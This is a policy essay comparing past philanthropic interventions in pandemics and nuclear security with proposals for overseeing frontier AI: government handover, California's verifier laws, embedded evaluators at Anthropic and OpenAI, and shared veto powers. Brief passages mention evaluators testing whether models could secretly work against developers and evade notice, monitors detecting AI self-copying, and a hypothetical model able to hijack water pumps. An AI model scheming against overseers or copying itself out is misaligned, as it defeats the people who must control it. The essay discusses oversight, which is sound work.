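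The genome project also differs from AI in how safely its results could be published. A published gene sequence was useful to almost everyone and posed little danger, so publishing it settled the question of control. An AI developer that published its most capable model would end its own monopoly but also give the model to people who wanted to misuse it. The genome project's practice of daily sharing would suit some kinds of AI safety research, such as methods for detecting deception, much better than the models themselves.

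### Britain's influenza plan

*Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first findings of Britain's official COVID-19 inquiry, concludes that the country was badly prepared for the pandemic. Many people had thought Britain was among the best-prepared countries. The government had spent years planning for influenza. Its only pandemic strategy dated from 2011, and officials virtually abandoned it when the coronavirus arrived.

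The strategy paid too little attention to preventing a disease from spreading. Britain had no system that it could expand in an emergency to test people, trace their contacts and isolate the infected. Hallett also found that the structure of responsible bodies was too complicated, that ministers heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion, and that advisers suffered from groupthink. Capability-based planning, which Mengesha and colleagues propose for AI, is meant to prevent this kind of mistake.

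Hallett could force witnesses to hand over documents, and 68 witnesses gave evidence in public. A foundation that backs the wrong plan doesn't face an inquiry of that kind. But the findings came out in July 2024, 13 years after the government wrote its strategy. The inquiry may improve preparation for the next pandemic, but neither Parliament nor voters had corrected the plan before it was needed.

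The donors who had worried about pandemics for longest were no better than the British government at judging which countries were ready. The Gates Foundation and Coefficient Giving helped pay for the Global Health Security Index, which in October 2019 ranked the United States first and Britain second of 195 countries for preparedness. The index also warned that no country was fully prepared, but its ranking was a poor guide to how countries fared a few months later.

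### Vaccines before the pandemic

Donors did better with vaccines. The Ebola epidemic that killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa between 2013 and 2016 made it clear that companies had little reason to develop vaccines for diseases that might never spread or that mainly affected poor countries. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) started in January 2017 to pay for that work, with $460 million from Germany, Japan, Norway, the Gates Foundation and Wellcome (CEPI, 2017). The two foundations each gave $100 million over five years (Fortune, 2017), together about 43 per cent of the initial money.

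Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. By 23 January, when the world had 581 confirmed cases, CEPI had agreed to fund three vaccines. Gavi's *Pandemic speed* recounts that CEPI took seven minutes to decide to back one of them, from the American company Moderna. CEPI already had contracts with the developers of the other two, Inovio and the University of Queensland, for vaccines against other diseases.

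Only Moderna's vaccine became important. Queensland abandoned its candidate in December 2020 because it could cause false positive results in HIV tests, and Inovio's never reached the market in Europe or the United States. That is a normal failure rate for early research, and CEPI had planned for it by backing many candidates. Its first eight COVID-19 programmes, which included the Oxford vaccine that AstraZeneca later produced, cost up to $29.2 million in total, according to GloPID-R's *CEPI advances 8 COVID-19 vaccine programmes*. CEPI eventually spent more than $1.5 billion, most of it from governments, on 14 candidates. CEPI's *COVID 19* reports that seven of them won approval from at least one regulator.

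The US programme, Operation Warp Speed, began in May 2020 and had committed about $18 billion by the end of that year, roughly 12 times as much as CEPI. This overstates the difference, because Warp Speed also bought hundreds of millions of doses for Americans, while CEPI left most buying to others. But the government's larger budget mattered for development as well. Warp Speed promised the American company Novavax $1.6 billion, while CEPI had promised it up to $388 million, although Wellcome describes the company's vaccine as "funded largely by CEPI".

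Warp Speed could also use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the US government give its contractors priority for supplies. CEPI had no such priority over other customers.

CEPI paid for the first batch of vaccine that Moderna made for human trials, and the first volunteer received it on 16 March 2020. CEPI's early start may have saved months, but its money probably did more to widen the choice of vaccines than to bring forward the first one. The vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech, which CEPI had not funded, was the first to win approval in Britain and the United States, and the NIH had also spent years working with Moderna.

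### Who got vaccines late

CEPI put conditions in its contracts that were meant to give poor countries fair access to vaccines. It also led COVAX, a scheme to buy vaccines and share them around the world, together with the World Health Organization and Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries. COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered less than half of that in time. It eventually delivered 2 billion doses to 146 countries and territories.

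By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of a COVID-19 vaccine, compared with about three in four in high-income countries. Rich governments had ordered early and paid in advance. India restricted vaccine exports from the spring of 2021, which cut off COVAX's main supplier for months. Moderna didn't agree to supply COVAX until May 2021, more than a year after CEPI had paid for its trial batch.

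A review summarised in CEPI (2021) called how CEPI had applied its access conditions "solid", but said that nobody could judge their real effect until people were using the vaccines. Judged by that effect, the conditions were too weak. CEPI's early grants were small compared with what Moderna could earn from rich governments, so CEPI had little power to demand timely access to doses. The same review noted that CEPI's work on vaccines for other diseases had slowed during 2020. The pandemic had drawn staff and attention away from preparing for the next emergency.

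Vaccine funding is a good comparison for work on defences but a poor one for the development of AI models. A donor could pay in advance for pathogen detection or for repairs to widely used software, and have contracts ready for an emergency. But vaccine makers and their funders both wanted a working product as soon as possible. In AI the product may be the source of the danger, and a funder who wants a developer to wait is asking it to give up revenue.

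### Uranium from Vinča

Private money helped to shape nuclear security before Turner became involved. In 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, funded Harvard research into what might happen to Soviet nuclear weapons. It also brought the researchers together with Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. That year Congress allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $400 million on securing and dismantling the weapons. The resulting programme deactivated more than 7,600 warheads. Carnegie deserves only part of the credit, because Nunn was already working on the problem, but it funded the research at a time when Congress could use it.

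Ten years later, Nunn and Turner founded the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which also helped produce the 2019 preparedness index. Turner pledged $250 million, largely in shares of the media company AOL Time Warner. The shares then lost most of their value, and NTI had less to spend than it expected.

NTI's best-known early project was at the Vinča Institute near Belgrade. The institute had about 48 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, roughly enough for two simple bombs, and guarded it poorly. The Yugoslav authorities would give up the uranium only if somebody also helped with the old reactor and its radioactive spent fuel. The US State Department could legally pay to move the uranium but not for that kind of clean-up, so NTI promised $5 million for the clean-up. In August 2002 a convoy guarded by about 1,200 soldiers and police took the uranium to Belgrade's airport, and a plane flew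 it to Russia.

The evidence of success is unusually clear here because the uranium left the site. Nobody can know whether a thief would otherwise have taken it, but $5 million is a low price for removing that risk, and without the money the deal might have taken much longer. In 2004 the US Department of Energy set up a programme to make such removals routine, and it has since dealt with several thousand kilograms of material. But the spent fuel at Vinča stayed there until 2010, and removing it cost tens of millions of dollars, mostly from governments.

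### The fuel bank

NTI's other large project was slower, and its benefit is harder to see. A country with nuclear power stations needs enriched uranium, but if it builds its own enrichment plant, it can also make material for bombs. In 2006 NTI offered the International Atomic Energy Agency $50 million, backed by the investor Warren Buffett, to create a reserve of reactor fuel. Countries could buy from the reserve if their usual supplier cut them off for political reasons, so they would have less need for their own plants.

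Buffett's money was conditional on governments contributing another $100 million in cash or uranium. The United States gave almost $50 million, and the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait and Norway supplied most of the rest. The agency's board approved the plan in December 2010, with six members abstaining. Some developing countries feared that the plan would become an excuse to deny them enrichment technology. The bank opened in Kazakhstan in 2017 and received its uranium in 2019, 13 years after the offer.

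There is little evidence that the bank has changed any country's plans. Iran continued to enrich uranium. The United Arab Emirates renounced enrichment, but in a 2009 agreement with the United States, ten years before the bank had any fuel. Like insurance, a reserve can be worth having even if nobody draws on it. Buffett's condition did, however, turn $50 million into $150 million and make governments joint owners of a project they might otherwise have left to a charity.

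### When the largest donor leaves

The MacArthur Foundation had supported work on nuclear weapons since the 1980s. In July 2021 Politico reported that it was leaving the field. MacArthur had been providing nearly half of all philanthropic funding for nuclear security. It made about $30 million in final grants to give grantees time to adjust, and stopped funding the field in 2023.

The foundation had a defensible reason. In 2015 it had set out to end the production of material for nuclear weapons and eliminate existing stocks, but an evaluation found no clear route to that goal in the political conditions of the time. A foundation that never stopped funding unsuccessful programmes would waste a great deal of money. But a programme can miss its most ambitious goal and still pay for experts whom governments will need in a crisis. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, seven months after the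 news of MacArthur's decision, and Russian leaders repeatedly hinted at using nuclear weapons.

After the MacArthur Foundation stopped funding nuclear security, philanthropic funding for the field fell from roughly $50 million a year to about $30 million. Newer funders such as Longview Philanthropy began giving, but on a smaller scale. Some researchers lost their jobs or moved to other subjects, and a field can't quickly replace someone who has spent 20 years learning how arms inspections work. The US government, meanwhile, was spending about $2 billion a year on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. MacArthur's exit therefore had little effect on how well uranium was guarded, but it did more harm to independent research, including criticism of government policy that a government was unlikely to fund.

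Governments also abandon programmes, as the Bush administration did with Project Impact. But a minister who ends a programme has to defend the decision to a legislature, which can restore the money, whereas MacArthur's grantees could only look for another donor.

NTI's work was easier because uranium is heavy, scarce and easy to count, and once a plane has taken it away, none is left behind. A stolen AI model can be copied any number of times, so nobody could be sure of having deleted every copy. The closest equivalent to uranium in AI is the advanced chip, which governments and a few manufacturers control.

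### What donors could and could not do

| Effort | Donors' money | Other money |
|---|---|---|
| Human genome | £205 million from Wellcome | $303.8 million from the US government in 1998 alone; $200 million planned for Celera |
| COVID-19 vaccines | $200 million of CEPI's first $460 million | About $18 billion for Operation Warp Speed |
| Vinča | $5 million from NTI | US funds for moving the uranium; tens of millions of dollars later for the spent fuel |
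| Nuclear fuel bank | $50 million from Buffett through NTI | About $100 million from governments |

Donors were most useful when they supplied a small sum that was missing at an important moment. NTI's $5 million mattered because it filled a gap left by American law, and CEPI's first grants mattered because no large government programme existed yet. To find such gaps, a donor needs staff who know a field in detail, including what officials are not allowed to pay for. This favours the specialised grantmakers in AI, although the preparedness index shows that specialists can be collectively wrong.

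Donors who acted early did not stay in charge. Once vaccines had to reach billions of people, governments and manufacturers decided who would get them. This loss of control is partly a success, because the best outcome for an early project is often that a government takes it over, as the Department of Energy did with uranium removals. Donors should therefore plan the handover from the start, as Buffett did by making his gift depend on contributions from governments.

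A field also can't count on a donor to stay. Turner's shares collapsed, and MacArthur chose to leave. The Wellcome Trust was a steadier partner for the genome project, perhaps partly because it no longer depended on the company behind its fortune. It had sold its last shares in the drug maker Wellcome in 1995, three years before it doubled its commitment to the project. Until donors with AI shares sell them, a field that relies on those donors is closer to NTI's position in 2002 than to the genome project's.

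None of these donors could compel anyone who didn't want their money or cooperation. CEPI couldn't overrule India's export restrictions, and NTI couldn't act at Vinča until the Yugoslav authorities agreed. Wellcome came closest to exercising authority, because sequencing laboratories needed its grants and wanted to belong to its project. Researchers and testers who depend on grants are in much the same position today, so a donor could require them to publish their methods or share their findings quickly, though it would have no such hold over frontier developers, who don't need the grants.

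## Ways of dividing the lead

Several proposals split the lead because no single candidate has both the knowledge and the authority needed to prepare for advanced AI. The proposals differ mainly in who sees the evidence of a danger and who can act on it.

### Donors start, governments take over

The case for early philanthropy that Berger made to Smith implies a handover. A donor pays for a first version of a project, shows that it works and then passes it to a government. Four things have to happen for the project to become a public function:

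1. The project produces something that officials can use without its founders, such as a written method or a trained team.
2. A particular agency wants it and puts someone in charge of it.
3. The legislature gives that agency a budget and, if the work depends on private information, the legal power to demand it.
4. The donor keeps paying until the public money arrives, because staff will leave if their salaries stop.

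The international monitoring network proposed by Bollinger and colleagues shows why the legal power matters. Researchers could start it with public evidence alone. The Loss of Control Observatory has already documented hundreds of incidents from conversations that users shared online. But Bollinger and colleagues rate the feasibility of detecting an AI system copying itself onto other computers as low for outsiders and high for anyone with a regulator's access. Donors could build the part of the network that watches public behaviour, but they would need governments to complete the network.

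Taking over a project needn't cost a government much. California's Government Operations Agency estimated that a register of AI auditors would cost it $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). Donors can also ask a government to take on a job. The Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organisation, did this when it wrote to a California legislator in support of the register.

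A government may leave a project to a donor because the donor is already paying for it. Andrew Carnegie dealt with this problem when funding public libraries by generally requiring a town to provide the site and promise an annual sum equal to a tenth of his gift for running costs. But those towns had asked for a library, whereas a government may not want a body that monitors AI if it could embarrass the government or a company it relies on.

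If no government ever takes on the project, the donor can fund it indefinitely, close it, or let AI companies fund it, which would make it less independent.

A later government can also undo a successful handover by cutting the budget, as happened to CISA. Donors therefore have a reason to keep funding a small independent group, so that someone outside the government still knows how to do the work and can criticise how officials do it.

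### Licensed private verification

Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed a different split in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). A government would set the results it wants, such as a maximum acceptable level of risk, and license private organisations to work out how to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one of these organisations, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that did the job badly. The government would need fewer technical specialists because it would oversee the licensed organisations instead of regulating developers directly.

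California signed two laws on 9 September 2026 that create part of this system. One of them, SB 813, covers "independent verification organisations", AI auditors that the state has recognised as experts in assessing risk. By 1 January 2028 the Government Operations Agency must decide how auditors apply for this status, what they must show and how they can lose it, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). It must also consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

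AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out certain AI audits in California without registering (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The requirement covers audits of the internal controls that a developer needs to comply with state law. For example, an auditor could check whether a developer had followed its own published safety framework, as state law requires.

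The two laws leave out the most important parts of Clark and Hadfield's design. SB 813 sets no safety goals and states that no developer has to hire a verifier. Verifiers must report to the state every year on their methods, funding and governance, but not on what they found in any company. Under AB 1405, the auditor gives its report to the developer it audited and has no duty to publish it or send it to the state.

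Earlier drafts of SB 813 were stronger in some ways. According to the version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state attorney general would have approved the certifiers, and a certifier would have had to withdraw approval from a model that no longer met its requirements. If someone sued over an injury, the court would also have presumed that the developer of a certified model took reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. Under the final law, an audit done to a recognised standard is relevant evidence in such a case but doesn't settle it.

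#### Shopping for a lenient verifier

If developers choose and pay their verifiers, a strict verifier may lose customers to a lenient one. Even without a bribe, a verifier may become more lenient once it notices that clients who got bad reports didn't come back. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many securities with the highest rating turned out to be nearly worthless.

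California offers several remedies. A verifier may charge market rates but not a fee that depends on its findings. It must be free of the developer's control, and the state can suspend it for conflicts of interest or for conduct that casts doubt on its competence. Under AB 1405, auditors can't check their own work or negotiate for a job with the developer during the audit. They must state in their reports what they couldn't examine and keep the supporting evidence for ten years.

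These rules don't stop a developer from hiring a different auditor next time. An earlier draft would have made auditors wait 12 months before taking a job with a company they had audited, but legislators dropped that rule. An auditor's employee can report the auditor for breaking the rules, but AB 1405 doesn't protect an employee who reports that the developer's AI is dangerous.

Good evidence supports a stronger remedy. In Gujarat, India, industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system on a random selection of plants (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their measurements repeated. Under the old system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really higher. Auditors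 in the new system reported far more truthfully, and the plants they checked then polluted less.

Measuring smoke is much easier than measuring whether an AI model is deceptive, so repeat checks would be harder in AI. But a state could still assign verifiers and pay them from a levy on developers. It would also have to make verification compulsory, because otherwise a developer that disliked its assigned verifier could go without one. Dropping the advantage in court reduced the reward for finding a lenient verifier, but it also reduced the reason to hire any verifier at all.

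### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have acted very differently on their leaders' September pledges to give outside evaluators employee-level access.

Negotiations over outside review began badly. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic then became more open in the talks, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. On 15 October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal systems. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

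| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | METR, with more limited roles for SecureBio and Accenture | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire |
| What they may see | METR sees roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Whatever OpenAI agrees each assessment needs, such as versions of a model saved during training, training data and monitoring records |
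| Publication | METR needs no approval; Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories | Apollo plans two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported that METR can say publicly whether it thinks Anthropic's redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. That gives Anthropic a reason to redact sparingly. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the company's work on chemical and biological weapons, still needs approval to publish.

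Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within that run.

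Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that OpenAI hasn't kept Altman's promise of employee-level access. The terms support his argument, because they give evaluators access only to selected material. Evaluators with that access mostly find the kinds of problems both sides expected, while an employee can come across a problem nobody asked about. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it may widen access later.

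Evaluators also need staff who feel free to talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report carried in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. That fear would make a wide right of access less useful, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

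#### Who pays, and who can stop the work

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate. Infobae adds that Anthropic wants evaluators to be financially and operationally independent of it. METR, which takes no fee, meets most of this standard. But a field of such evaluators would need many more donors, preferably without shares in AI companies.

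Goodfire is a less independent choice. It studies the inner workings of models, and its findings at OpenAI are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned the idea down. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work. That work could still make OpenAI's models safer, but it shouldn't count as outside scrutiny.

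Anthropic compares its plan to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) reply in *Who Can Say No?* that bank supervision depends on three things an embedded evaluator lacks: pay that the bank can't stop, a known series of steps from a question to a warning to an order, and the ultimate power to act, for example by freezing a product. The point about pay is unfair to METR, but the other two are correct. If Anthropic ignored a warning from METR, METR could only publish its concerns, subject to redactions.

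Publication still puts some pressure on companies, especially now that Anthropic has public shareholders and California has sued OpenAI. But it works slowly, and it works best on a company that cares about its reputation for safety. It is weaker when redactions hide the evidence, as they did in METR's review of Anthropic's acceleration.

### Several centres that can refuse

*Who Can Say No?* proposes that many organisations should each be able to refuse, without waiting for the others. It asks every organisation that builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI to answer three questions in public:

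- Who inside the organisation can stop a system, and who answers for letting it go ahead?
- Who outside checks that decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

An acceptable answer names a person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a power to stop that someone has used or tested. An organisation that has never tested its power to stop should say so.

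Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to begin by publishing who holds each power, a record of important decisions, and, for each new model, how long it took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Their example of the delay they want to measure is the roughly two months OpenAI took to understand the early signs of the Hugging Face attack.

Each of the other centres has its own means of refusing:

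- **Governments** can decline to buy AI from a supplier that hasn't answered the questions, and legislatures can attach the same condition to military budgets. A secret programme would keep its records classified but would have to admit that they exist.
- **Investors** can put the questions to the AI companies they own and to the much larger number of companies that use AI. They can publish who answered, vote against directors and withhold money.
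- **Companies and public services that use AI**, such as banks and hospitals, can question a supplier before signing a contract. They can also name someone who may overrule the system and count how often that person does.

None of this needs a treaty or a new law. But developers would still decide whether to release their own models, so Rosenbacke and colleagues describe two later stages. In the first, developers would sign a contract giving an outside supervisor the power to stop certain actions, such as releasing a model above a stated level of ability. All the developers would pay into a common fund for the supervisors. The contract would take effect only once enough developers had signed, so that the first to sign wouldn't be alone in slowing down. The second stage would be legislation, because a company could withdraw from a contract when it mattered most.

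The case for starting with publication rests partly on a list of fifty older mechanisms, from referees to product recalls, almost all of which began as a single rule that one party adopted. Rosenbacke and colleagues chose the examples themselves. They included failures such as the 737 MAX, but rules that one party adopted and nobody copied are easy to forget, so the list can't show how often a small start leads to a strong system. They also disclose that three of them work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend, though neither this nor the choice of examples makes the proposal wrong.

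#### When everyone can refuse, will anyone?

When many people could deal with a problem, each may leave it to the others. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann modelled this mathematically in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). To apply his model to AI, suppose n hospitals use the same AI system, and any one of them could get a fault fixed by refusing to buy the system. A hospital that refuses loses c, and each hospital gains v from the repair, where v is larger than c. If there is only one hospital, it refuses.

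If there are several, each would prefer someone else to do it. Let q be the probability that a given hospital waits. The hospitals settle at the point where refusing and waiting are equally attractive:

c = v · qⁿ⁻¹

The right-hand side is what a hospital expects to lose by waiting, because it gets no repair if all the others wait too. The probability that nobody refuses is qⁿ, and it rises with the number of hospitals. If refusing costs half of what the repair is worth, that probability is 25 per cent with two hospitals, 42 per cent with five and 48 per cent with twenty.

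One customer's refusal to buy would rarely be enough to change a frontier developer's plans, and an investor who sells shares passes them to someone who may care less about the developer's practices. A government with a large contract could have more influence, because a developer might change its practices to keep the contract.

Rosenbacke and colleagues answer the objection by insisting on a named person for each decision. If one person has the power to stop a release and must explain not using it, n is effectively one for that release. This is a good answer inside a company or for a supervisor, but it does little for investors and customers, since no one of them is responsible for the outcome.

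Even a sole supervisor may hesitate to act. The Swiss financial regulator had strong powers over the bank Credit Suisse and had worried about it for years, but it never used the strongest of those powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose that supervisors record their decisions not to act, as well as their decisions to act.

### One danger, four arrangements

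Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased model. The model finds an unknown flaw in software that many water companies use and shows that it could use the flaw to take over their pumps. The developer could fix its safeguards in three months, but a rival is about to release a similar product.

| Arrangement | Who learns of it | Who decides on release | Who pays | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
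| Donor-funded monitor | The developer alone, unless it tells someone | The developer | Donors pay the monitor; the developer bears the cost of delay | The developer, to its board and later perhaps a court |
| The same monitor after a government takes it over | An agency, if the law lets it demand test results | The agency, if the law lets it block a release | Taxpayers, and the developer for the delay | A minister, to the legislature |
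| California's verifiers | The developer, and a verifier if it has hired one | The developer | The developer | The developer, in court if someone is harmed |
| Embedded evaluators | METR at Anthropic, probably within days; at OpenAI, perhaps nobody outside | The developer | Donors pay METR; the developer bears the cost of delay | The developer, to readers of any published report |
| Several centres, before a contract | The public learns that a decision exists, but not the details | The developer | The developer, and any customer or investor who refuses | A named manager |
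| Several centres, under a contract | The supervisor, in full | The supervisor can stop the release | The developers' common fund pays the supervisor; the developer bears the cost of delay | The manager and the supervisor |

A donor-funded monitor that watches public behaviour would almost certainly miss this danger, because an unreleased model has no public users. Under California's laws, a verifier might discover it while checking whether the developer had followed its safety framework, but the verifier's report would go to the developer, which would already know about the danger.

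METR's team at Anthropic would be much better placed to hear about the discovery, because staff may discuss risks with them as they would with a colleague. METR could then warn the public that the model was dangerous without describing the flaw. At OpenAI, neither METR's nor Apollo's assessment covers hacking ability, so they might not hear about the discovery.

Only a government with the necessary law or a supervisor with a contract could hold back a release against the developer's wishes, and both have limited power over rival developers. A supervisor's contract binds only the companies that have signed it. A government can stop every developer in its territory, which is a strong reason to replace the contract with a law. But it would still need other governments to stop developers abroad.

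Holding back the model wouldn't repair the pumps either. Someone would have to tell the software's maker and the water companies about the flaw before the rival's model found it too, and none of the four arrangements assigns anyone that job. A national cyber agency is the obvious choice, since it can warn utilities privately and help them install a fix. The model's developer would need to know whom to call there, and the agency would need enough staff to respond.
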